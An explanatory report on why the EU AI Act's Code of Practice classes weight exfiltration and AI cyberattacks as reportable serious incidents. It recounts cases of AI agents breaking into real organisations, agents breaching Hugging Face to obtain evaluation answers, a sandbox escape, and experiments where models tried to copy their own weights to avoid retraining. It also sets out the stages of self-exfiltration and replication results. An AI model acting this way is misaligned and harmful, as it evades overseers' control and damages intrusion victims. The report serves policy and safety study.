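# Exfiltration of AI model weights and cyberattacks by AI systems as reportable serious incidents

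## What has to be reported, by whom and to whom?

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that develop the most capable AI models to report serious incidents to the European Commission. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, details how they can meet this duty. The Code's text, as it appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks" as one of the reporting categories.

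The category covers two events that have little in common technically. An exfiltration occurs when a person or the model itself gains access to the model's weights. In a cyberattack, the model helps break into someone's computers, and its weights may stay where they are.

### Weights, copies and agents

A language model turns text into numbers, puts those numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The weights, which legal texts often call parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out more or less random, and training gradually adjusts them, over an enormous quantity of text, until the outputs become useful. The weights contain what the model has learned. They are stored as ordinary files. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one hard drive.

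To run a copy of a model, a person needs the files containing its weights, software that performs the operations in the right order, and processors with enough fast memory to hold the weights while they work. The largest models need specialised AI chips, usually many at once. This is expensive, though far cheaper than training the model, and it does not require the cooperation of the company that trained it. The holder of a copy can also change how the model behaves by training it further. Ordinary customers, by contrast, send text to the company's servers and receive text back, while the company keeps the weights and can filter requests, keep logs and close accounts.

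A chatbot and an agent can run on the same weights. A chatbot produces text, and the person who reads it decides what to do next. An agent is a model connected to tools such as a command line or a browser. Software around the model carries out the commands in its output, feeds the results back as new input and repeats the cycle, sometimes for hundreds of steps without anyone checking each one. Developers often confine agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep their actions from affecting outside systems.

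The Code lists tool use and autonomous operation among the model capabilities from which large-scale risks can arise. It also lists access to tools and the level of human oversight as sources of risk, which depend on how someone sets up the model, not on its weights. The same model may only answer questions in a chat window but probe a network once it has access to a command line.

### Who owes a report, and who receives it

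Article 55 of the Act requires companies within its scope to test their models, assess and reduce the risks, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyber threats (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*). Under paragraph 1(c), they must also "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Companies must therefore keep records before they have anything to report. The Code gives the practical reason that, by the time a company notices an incident, the relevant information may be scattered across its systems, or newer data may have overwritten it.

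The provider must report. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as the company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. This applies whether or not users pay, and wherever the company has its headquarters. Article 55 does not apply to a firm that only uses somebody else's model, which is called a "deployer". It also does not apply to the victim of an attack, unless the victim is a provider of such models too.

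Article 55 also applies only to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act defines systemic risk as risk that is specific to capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models, with effects large enough to matter across the Union's market or society. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, named GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as models already in the class in July 2025.

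The number of companies covered is less certain than the formula suggests. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would qualify. They warned that the threshold might soon stop singling out the most advanced models, because estimates put hundreds of models above it within a few years. They urged the Commission to revise the threshold.

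Reports go to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national competent authorities, the bodies each member state puts in charge of the Act. The AI Office, which supervises the providers of general-purpose models, is part of the Commission, and legally a reference to one is a reference to the other. Article 55 applies the Act's confidentiality rules to the information the AI Office obtains, including trade secrets. Signatories of the Code recognise that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

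The rules imposing this duty took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission could not enforce the rules by demanding information, requiring access to a model or ordering a recall until 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) reports that the Commission made its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, some of which concerned the security of models and their monitoring after release.

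### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49), in the version of May 2026, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of four harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under Union law that protect fundamental rights;
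- serious harm to property or to the environment.

Whether an incident meets the definition depends on its consequences, not on the size of the fault, so a small fault that leads to a death qualifies. The words "directly or indirectly" broaden the definition considerably, because the AI system need not be the immediate cause of the harm. But the list does not include stolen weights or cyberattacks as such, and it is debatable how well the Code's category fits within it.

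The European Commission's *Recital 115*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, also treats the two matters separately. It says a provider should report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Two sentences later, it lists accidental leakage, unauthorised release and theft as things the provider should protect the model against. The word "development" suggests that an incident can count even if it happens before any customer has used the model.

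### The standing of the Code

Much of the detail about breaches comes from the Code, not the Act, so the Code's legal weight matters. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. It says the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. In September 2026 the Commission's list of signatories had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta had announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and it was not on the list. xAI had signed only one of the Code's three chapters, Safety and Security. That chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, and from here on "the Code" means that chapter.

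A company that doesn't sign the Code must still report serious incidents, because the duty comes from Article 55 of the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), the Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code when it assesses their compliance. Other providers must explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with each of the Code's measures, and can expect more requests for information. A signatory may withdraw from the Code at any time.

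CSET says signing the Code brings a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume a company that follows the Code also complies with the Act. Article 55, however, attaches that presumption to European harmonised standards, which are formal technical standards that the Commission requests, and lets providers "rely on" a code of practice until such a standard appears. Signing is therefore good evidence of compliance but not a guarantee.

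### What "exfiltration" covers

The Code's glossary defines "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" as "access or transfer of weights or associated assets of a model", where this happens "from their secure storage by the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor". This is wider than the ordinary security meaning of exfiltration, which is moving data out of a network.

Access alone is enough to meet the definition, even if the intruder who reaches the stored weights takes no files. The provider therefore does not have to prove that a copy exists elsewhere, which may be impossible.

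The Code does not define "associated assets". Recital 115 lists algorithms, servers and data sets alongside weights as things to secure. Training code and the encryption keys for the weights would be natural candidates too, but the Code does not specify whether they are included. "Secure storage" is also unclear. While a model runs, its weights sit unencrypted in a server's working memory, unless the provider uses special hardware to prevent that. The Code's list of protective measures treats weights in storage, in transit and in use separately, so on a literal reading, taking weights from a running machine is not taking them from storage. But the Code is meant to be interpreted by its purpose, and it would be odd if whether a theft counted depended on which part of the computer the weights were taken from.

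The definition covers outside thieves, spies and competitors, as well as a model that exfiltrates itself. The "and/or" also covers a person and a model working together. It is less clear whether the definition covers insiders. An engineer who has permission to read the weights and carries a copy home is hardly an "unauthorised actor" in the literal sense, although the transfer is plainly unauthorised. Elsewhere, the Code counts both disgruntled employees and model self-exfiltration as insider threats, so its drafters presumably meant to include the engineer.

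The wording has the opposite quirk for models, because "unauthorised" applies to the actor and not to "the model itself". Read literally, the wording would treat an agent as exfiltrating itself even if it copied its own weights from one server to another at its developers' request. Only the surrounding category, a serious cybersecurity *breach*, excludes such routine engineering.

The definition does not cover a provider deliberately publishing a model's weights for anyone to download (an open-weight release), because the provider has authorised it. The Code's security duties for a model end once its weights are public or securely deleted, and they do not apply to a model less capable than one already available for download. Neither exception extends to incident reporting, so a provider that has published its weights may still have to report a cyberattack involving the model if it learns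 of one.

On its face, the definition does not cover imitation, in which a competitor sends a model many questions through its public interface and trains a second model on the answers. The second model may come to behave much like the first, but its weights are different numbers and nobody has touched the originals. To reduce exfiltration, the Code recommends limiting the rate of output from interfaces that have access to the weights, which implies that its drafters thought the weights themselves could possibly be extracted through an interface. The distinction is therefore not perfectly clear, because copying a model's behaviour and extracting its weights can both look like heavy use of an interface.

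An agent can escape its sandbox without exfiltrating itself. It may send commands to machines across the internet while its weights stay on the provider's servers, and the provider can still switch it off. If it attacks those machines, the event belongs under the category's other heading, cyberattacks by AI systems.

### Three kinds of AI cyberattack

The Code's glossary doesn't define "cyberattack". It does define "including" as introducing a minimum rather than a complete list, so a "serious cybersecurity breach" covers at least cyberattacks and exfiltration. Reporting is triggered if the model's involvement led to the breach, directly or indirectly, or if the provider suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that it did. This wording covers events that differ greatly in how much of the work the model did and in whether any person intended the attack.

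In the simplest case, an attacker uses a model as a tool, asking it to explain a software weakness or write part of a program, and then carries out the attack by hand. The model helps with only part of the attack, and the requests may look like ordinary programming.

In the next case, a person picks the target and the aim, and an agent carries out most of the attack with occasional instructions. The agent looks for weaknesses, tries them and acts on the results. There is still a human culprit with a motive. This case differs from the first in degree, and two investigators could reasonably classify the same attack differently. Both cases come under what the Code calls cyber offence, which includes making attacks easier for people who would otherwise lack the skill.

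In the third case, an AI agent attacks a target that nobody told it to attack, typically while doing some other task. This includes cases where developers asked the agent to break into a practice target and it broke into a real organisation instead, because nobody chose that organisation as a target. The Code's risk of "loss of control", in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, also applies here.

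In the best-known example, Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed in July 2026 a breach by an autonomous agent. Five days later, OpenAI traced the breach to agents built on two of its models. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the agents as acting in unanticipated ways during an internal evaluation. Later in July, Anthropic announced that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

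Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of the incidents before these became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This does not necessarily mean that the companies filed formal reports. OpenAI later confirmed that some of its AI systems had also infiltrated RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages, in May 2026. The company said the systems had used the site only to reach the internet for harmless tasks, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had submitted no formal incident report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident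 must be before it has to be reported. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

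## Why are stolen weights and AI cyberattacks classed as serious?

Weight theft is serious mainly because nobody can undo it, and an AI cyberattack is serious mainly because it can move faster and hit more targets at once than a human team could. The Code doesn't explain why these events are reportable. The closest it comes to a justification is its first appendix, reproduced by Future of Life Institute, which sets out how providers should identify systemic risks. Two of the four risks that every provider must assess under the appendix, loss of control and cyber offence, bear directly on these events. The appendix also lists "contributing characteristics" of systemic risks, such as how quickly a risk can materialise and how hard it is to reverse.

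### What a thief gets

A company can reset stolen passwords to make them useless, but stolen model weights keep working even if the provider replaces its own model. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the Code, defined secure deletion as deleting weights from every device that stores them, so that nobody can retrieve or reconstruct them. A provider can do this only on devices it controls. Even if the police seize the thief's computers, they can't show that no other copy exists.

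Most of the model's safeguards also disappear. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed several that providers might use, including cleaning the training data, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and restricting access to vetted users. Filters and access restrictions run on the provider's servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy. Refusals are part of the weights and come with the copy, but further training can weaken or remove them at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. The final Code lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as a source of risk. Cleaning the training data lasts longest because the model never learned what the provider took out, though a thief can try to train the model on the missing material.

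A thief may not need to remove a model's refusals. The Code requires providers to give their evaluation teams the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, so that tests show what it can do. Anyone who steals that version gets a model that has had little or no training to refuse.

The provider also can't monitor a stolen copy on someone else's machines, because it can't read the logs, and it has no customer account to close. If the thief uses the copy in an attack a year later, the provider will probably never know that its model was involved. The theft may therefore be the last event the provider can observe, which is a good reason to require a report of the theft itself instead of waiting for the harm.

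Finally, the thief gets the model without paying to train it. This matters to people other than the provider because the cost of training limits how many organisations can have such a model. The provider's commercial loss alone would hardly justify a report to a regulator. The third draft also counted algorithmic insights, training data and training code among the "associated assets" that a provider should protect. These could help a rival train its next model, so they may stay useful after the stolen weights are out of date.

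If a model exfiltrates itself and runs somewhere else, possibly nobody controls it, which is almost exactly the Code's risk of loss of control. That risk fits ordinary theft less well, because a human thief controls the stolen copy even though the provider does not. The danger of theft is what the thief does with the model, including cyber offence.

### What AI adds to a cyberattack

People broke into computers long before language models existed, so the case for classing AI cyberattacks as serious depends on what AI changes. One change is speed, since an agent can read the result of one command and issue the next within seconds, and it can work through the night.

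The number of attempts also matters. A provider or attacker can run many agents from the same weights, limited only by the available processors. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts, and 97% in ten. Real attempts are not fully independent, because agents built on the same model tend to fail in the same places and a failed attempt may alert the defenders. But an agent that fails most of the time can still be dangerous if it can try repeatedly.

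AI also lowers the skill an attack requires. Breaking into a company involves a long sequence of different tasks, and someone who can't do one of them gets stuck, but an agent can do that task for them. The Code's description of cyber offence covers this, along with automated discovery of weaknesses and attacks at larger scale. No person needs the skill or the motive when an agent attacks a target that nobody chose, as in the Hugging Face breach of July 2026.

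### How capable the models are

Some of the best public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to carry out a multi-stage intrusion. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 of 10.

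The numbers soon rose. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in a later round, Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a 7-step attack on a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 runs.

These ranges are easier than a real, well-defended network. The agents start with initial access, so they don't have to break in. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests, UK AI Security Institute finds* notes that the simulated company network also had no active defences, so nobody was trying to detect or remove the agent. With only ten runs, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The results are good evidence that both models can finish the attack, but only weak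 evidence of which is better at it.

AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by roughly how long each would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months since late 2024, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). The revision raises the implied growth in task length from about 2.8 times a year to almost six times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether they mark a new, faster trend and describes its set of tasks as narrow, so extrapolating far ahead would be unwise.

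AI systems are improving at a similar pace outside cybersecurity. Help Net Security cites an estimate by METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, that their capability in software engineering has doubled roughly every 4.2 months since late 2024. The Decoder reports that AISI considers skill at cyberattacks to be increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, rather than something developers specifically trained for. If AISI is right, a provider can't avoid the risk by not building a hacking tool, and a thief who steals a general model gets its hacking skills too.

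In *Path to Astra*, in September 2026, OpenAI designated a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, as its first at the Critical cyber level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Critical is the level above High. The designation is OpenAI's judgement of its own product, and it can serve as advertising as well as a warning. OpenAI also said it would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities, but that restriction works only while no one else has the weights.

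### How both events compare with the Code's list

The Code lists six contributing characteristics of systemic risk. They describe risks in general, so they can't be used to decide whether a particular incident is serious, but they show where the case for classing stolen weights and AI cyberattacks as serious is strong.

The strongest reason to class stolen weights as serious is that the harm can be irreversible. The Code describes risks of this kind as creating persistent changes that are permanent or take extraordinary effort to remedy. Harm from cyberattacks varies more, since a company can often rebuild its systems from backups but can't take back data an intruder has already read.

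High velocity, by contrast, fits AI cyberattacks better than stolen weights. It means that a risk can materialise faster than anyone can respond, as it can when an agent works at machine speed. Weights can also be stolen quickly. The two-terabyte model from the previous section would take about four and a half hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. But the harm to the public comes later, when someone uses the copy.

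Both events can cascade into further risks. An intruder who breaks into a software supplier may reach its customers, and a stolen model can help with new attacks, possibly on another provider's weights. Both are also asymmetric, in that a few people or events can do disproportionate damage. One employee with the right access may be enough to lose the weights, and one badly confined agent may be enough to start an attack.

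The remaining characteristics are dependence on the model's capabilities and on its reach, or how widely people use it. AISI's results support the link with capability. Reach matters for cyberattacks because more users mean more potential attackers. It matters much less for theft because an unreleased model may be the one most worth stealing.

### Objections

One objection is that stolen weights lose their value quickly. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by months, so an attacker could wait and download a similar model legally. The Code follows the same logic when it exempts models weaker than a downloadable one from its security duties. There is also evidence that a lead in cyber capability can be short. Axios observed that within about a month of Mythos Preview's announcement, GPT-5.5 had nearly caught up with it, shrinking the head start that defenders had expected. But GPT-5.5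 is closed, so its arrival did not give attackers a copy without safeguards.

How much a few months matter depends on how fast models improve. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a stolen model that is six months ahead of the best downloadable one can complete tasks about 2.4 times as long. With a one-year lead, the factor is almost six. Rapid progress makes a stolen model outdated sooner, but it also increases the advantage each month of lead provides. Defenders also need those months to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have equally capable tools. The objection is a good reason to treat the theft of an old model as less urgent, but it is much less convincing for a model that the provider has not yet released.

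Hardware is another possible limit. The two-terabyte model would fill the memory of 25 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes each, and running it would take extra memory. Most individuals could not get that many chips, but a government or a large company could, and a criminal group might rent them or compress the weights to fit on fewer. Hardware limits how many copies a thief can run, and so the scale of an attack, more than whether the thief can use the model at all. It may be a bigger obstacle for a model that has exfiltrated itself, which would have to obtain the computing power without its provider noticing.

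The objection to including cyberattacks is that breaking into computers is already a crime, and many victims already have to report it, whether or not AI was involved, so the provider shouldn't have to report it again. The Code's drafters initially had some sympathy with this view. The second draft allowed a provider that had already reported an incident under another framework, such as NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, to send the AI Office the same report.

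But a victim's report and a provider's report contain different information. The victim knows which of its systems the intruder reached, but usually can't know what instructions the model received, which safeguards failed, or whether the same thing is happening to other victims. Under the final Code, the provider's report should include this sort of detail, including the model's inputs and outputs and any circumvention of its safeguards. The provider can also change the model, which the victim can't. Criminal liability usually requires that a person intended the attack, and there may be no such person if an agent chose the target itself.

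The objection is strongest where the model's contribution was small. If an attacker asked a chatbot to correct a few lines of code, the AI Office would learn little it could use from a second report. A duty to report all such cases would produce so many reports that the important ones would be harder to find.

### How the category entered the Code

The category was a late addition. The first draft of the Code appeared on 14 November 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). That draft already included measures to protect unreleased weights, but its drafters had not decided how to define a serious incident, and they asked for comments on whether to use the Act's definition or write another for general-purpose models.

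The second draft followed on 19 December 2024, according to a European Commission timeline. It adopted the Act's definition, with its four harms, and providers were to concentrate on incidents that were easier to identify, such as deaths and damage to infrastructure. It had no category for cybersecurity and no fixed reporting deadline. Providers had to avoid "undue delay", and the acceptable delay depended on how serious the incident was and whether it was ongoing. A separate commitment on security covered theft of weights as something for providers to prevent.

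The third draft introduced both the category and its deadline in March 2025. Providers would have to report "a serious cybersecurity incident" involving their model, or "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", immediately and within five days at most. They could no longer send a NIS2 report instead. The drafters explained that commenters on the second draft had wanted clearer timelines and perhaps a tiered system, so they adapted Article 73 of the Act, which governs incident reports for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Article 73 has deadlines of two, ten and fifteen days, and the draft's other tiers match them. It has no five-day tier and no category for cyberattacks or stolen weights, so the drafters must have added these themselves. Their summary of changes doesn't explain why they chose five days.

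The third draft also defined cyberattacks as unauthorised actions against computer infrastructure that compromise the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability of its content". An agent that broke into a system and only read files would have met this definition, because it compromised the files' confidentiality. The final Code, which CSET dates to 10 July 2025, omits the definition.

The final text also extended the reporting duty to breaches where the provider only suspects its model's involvement. Under the third draft, the five days to report began when the provider became aware of the incident. They now begin when it becomes aware that its model was involved, which could be weeks later if the attack was on another company's network.

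## Have model weights been taken, by people or by a model?

People have leaked the weights of language models at least twice. No company or government appears to have confirmed that a leading closed model's weights were stolen, or that a model took its own weights outside an experiment. Some models can now carry out most of the steps involved in tests, but against much weaker defences than a large provider is likely to have.

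### Leaked weights

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023. It sent the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and soon anyone could download them. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it couldn't recall the ones people already had. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops.

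Mistral AI had a similar leak in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was a compressed version of an older Mistral model. He said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it.

In both cases the company had given the weights to outsiders, so nobody had to break into its storage. It is doubtful whether such a leak would meet the Code's definition of exfiltration, because the files left the computer of a recipient who was allowed to have them. The Act's reporting duty did not exist yet, and LLaMA would have been too small for it anyway. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. The largest LLaMA had 65 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives about 5.5 × 10^23 operations,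 roughly an eighteenth of the Act's threshold.

The leak also harmed Meta less than it would harm a company that depends on keeping its weights closed. Meta published the weights of the successor, Llama 2, in July of the same year.

### Stolen secrets and stolen access

The best-documented theft from an AI developer involved information about hardware and software, not model weights. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The secrets described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer.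 A rival could use this information to help train its own models, but could not obtain Google's models from it.

A judge overturned part of former Google engineer Ding's conviction in August 2026, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. He threw out the espionage part because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, when taking the files, that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The trade-secret convictions stood, and the judge later sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

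The case is still relevant to weights because it shows how long an insider can keep taking files. Ding copied files for about a year and was still working at Google in December 2023, when he downloaded them to his own computer. But two thousand pages are a tiny fraction of the data in a two-terabyte model, so an insider copying weights would probably be easier to notice.

Other accusations have yet to be proved. Mint's *Theft of trade secrets is on the rise* reports that Elon Musk's company xAI is suing a former engineer for allegedly taking secrets about its chatbot Grok. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over a hidden recorder that the company's staff had found behind a television in an executive conference room. Meetings there often covered proprietary research and product plans, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing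 Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Such a recorder could capture valuable research ideas but couldn't copy weights.

Criminals also steal access to closed models. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting, reports that Google's researchers found access to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models on sale in underground markets at discounts of up to 97%. Buyers get someone else's account, not the weights, and some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider closes it.

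### What a model would have to do

To exfiltrate itself, a model would have to reach its own weights, move them off the provider's network, obtain computing power elsewhere and keep the copy running there. Failure at any stage would end the attempt, so if each stage had an independent 60% chance of success, the attempt would succeed only 13% of the time.

The UK AI Security Institute's benchmark for these skills, RepliBench, has 20 evaluations covering obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, copying a model onto it, and persisting there. In one task, a model has to pass financial services' identity checks, and in another it has to buy computing power from a cloud provider. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20. The best model from early 2023 had a success rate below 5%. By the summer of 2025, two models, which the report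 does not name, had exceeded 60%.

That is a large improvement, but the tasks are simplified. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a model that succeeds at them may not succeed at the real versions, which it would have to complete in sequence without being detected. The Institute considered models unlikely to manage this in real-world conditions. The figures also predate Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

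A newer experiment by Palisade Research combines several of the stages. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) instructed agents to break into a second machine, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and start the copy. An attempt succeeded if the copy then answered requests. They tested several open-weight Qwen models, which copied their own weights, and Claude and GPT models, which copied Qwen's because they run on their providers' servers and had no access to their own. The table gives results for five of the models on the first target, excluding attempts in which the agent refused the task.

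| Model | Attempts | Took full control of target | Copied weights | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) |

The older Claude models could break in but failed at later steps. Opus 4 took control of the target every time but usually failed to copy the weights. Opus 4.5 usually copied them but could not get the copy to work. Opus 4.6, released nine months after Opus 4, usually copied the weights and got the copy to work.

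GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy. GPT-5.4 refused 46 times and produced a working copy in 12 of the other 36 attempts, or 33%, which is the better measure of its skill. Counting refusals as failures lowers the rate to 15%, which better reflects how often a person giving it these instructions would get a copy.

### Reaching and moving the weights

Air and colleagues' experiment provides little evidence about the first stage, because the weights were on the machine where the agents' commands ran and nothing kept the agents away from them. A provider's protected storage is a much harder target, so Claude copying Qwen's weights is no evidence that Claude could reach its own. The copying is closer to a theft by an outsider who uses an agent. An agent that a provider uses for its own engineering might start with much more access to the weights than an outside intruder would, so its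 permissions could matter as much as its skill.

The weights were also fairly easy to move. Qwen3.5-122B's weights take up about 119 gigabytes, roughly a seventeenth of the size of the two-terabyte model in the earlier examples, and each complete replication took 30 to 60 minutes. Larger files take longer to move, which gives the provider more time to notice.

In a minority of successful runs, agents found the same model on Hugging Face and downloaded it instead of moving the weights. Air and colleagues had not suggested this, and they saw it most often with Opus 4.6. The shortcut was sensible for the task, but it would not work for a closed model, whose weights are not available for download.

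### Obtaining computing power and keeping the copy running

The UK AI Security Institute found in 2025 that the leading models did best at simplified versions of the early steps, obtaining money and computing power. A model could get computing power by renting hardware or taking over someone else's. Air and colleagues tested only the second route, on unusually convenient targets. They told the agents which machine to attack and set that machine up with a single easy weakness, no active defences, suitable chips and enough disk space.

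Outside the laboratory, an agent would first have to find such a machine. Air and colleagues think this is probably the main bottleneck, because few servers reachable from the internet have the right chips. Qwen3.5-122B needs two high-end AI chips, while Qwen3.6-27B runs on one. The two-terabyte model would need at least 25, so results with the smaller models don't necessarily apply to the largest closed ones.

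LB.ua reports that criminals and state-linked groups have broken into companies' cloud servers and run their own AI models on them at the victims' expense. One case involved a Chinese cyber-espionage group. A model that exfiltrated itself could in principle run on a hijacked server too, either by breaking into one or by having human accomplices provide it.

The leading models tested on RepliBench did worse at the later steps of copying themselves onto new hardware and keeping access to it. Air and colleagues' experiment shows progress on copying. In one demonstration, they started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with one prompt. It broke into a machine in the United States and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland spread to a machine in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers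 then stopped it.

This was one demonstration on machines that the researchers had prepared, so it gives no success rate. They measured success rates separately with Qwen3.5-122B, starting each step from a copy that an earlier successful run had left behind. The model succeeded in 19% of attempts on the first target, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. Multiplying these rates gives about a one in a thousand chance of completing all three steps without retries. An agent that could retry, or a stronger model, would do better.

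No one tried to find or remove the copies, either. Running for a few hours on an undefended machine is much easier than lasting for weeks on hardware whose owner wants it back. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) introduces a test that comes closer to the harder case because an automated process periodically scales down the services an agent has deployed.

While these capabilities have grown, self-replication has become less prominent in companies' safety rules. Anthropic originally listed it as a trigger for stronger safeguards but no longer did by 2026, according to Air and colleagues. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a model's release.

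### Whether a model would try

In experiments, models given an apparent chance to copy their weights have sometimes tried to do so. These experiments are disputed because the researchers create the circumstances that prompt the attempt. In one experiment that Air and colleagues cite, Claude 3 Opus tried to exfiltrate its weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents about a plan to retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The rate in the control condition was 0.5%.

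The higher figures show that the model could behave this way in the right circumstances. A sceptic can conclude from the 0.5% that the researchers produced the behaviour themselves, but a real deployment might create those circumstances by accident. The experiment can't show how likely that is.

It is also unclear what counts as an attempt. Air and colleagues cite another study, in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster of servers and were under operational pressure. Starting another copy of a program is a normal way to handle more work, and the weights can stay under the company's control. Such a result may be evidence of poor judgement about resources but not of intent to escape.

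Another objection is that a model may behave differently if it can tell that it is in a test. The UK AI Security Institute saw this in a few transcripts from its evaluations. The behaviour can still do harm. *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, by Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, reports that in 2026 Claude models attacked real organisations that they treated as part of an exercise.

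By December 2025, the Institute had found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate themselves. This is reassuring about the models it tested, but those models are now at least a year old.

### Why a sandbox escape is different

An agent that escapes its sandbox usually leaves its weights behind, because only text and other data pass between the sandbox and the servers that run the model. If the provider stops running the model, the agent stops too.

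Programs that the agent has already placed elsewhere may continue to do damage. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model uploaded malicious software to a public registry, and the software stole credentials from a security company that downloaded it, according to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). The software could work without the model, and spreading it did not require the model's weights.

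OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to an evaluation, and they did not need their own weights for that either. Air and colleagues also note that Claude Mythos Preview transferred no weights in an earlier sandbox escape.

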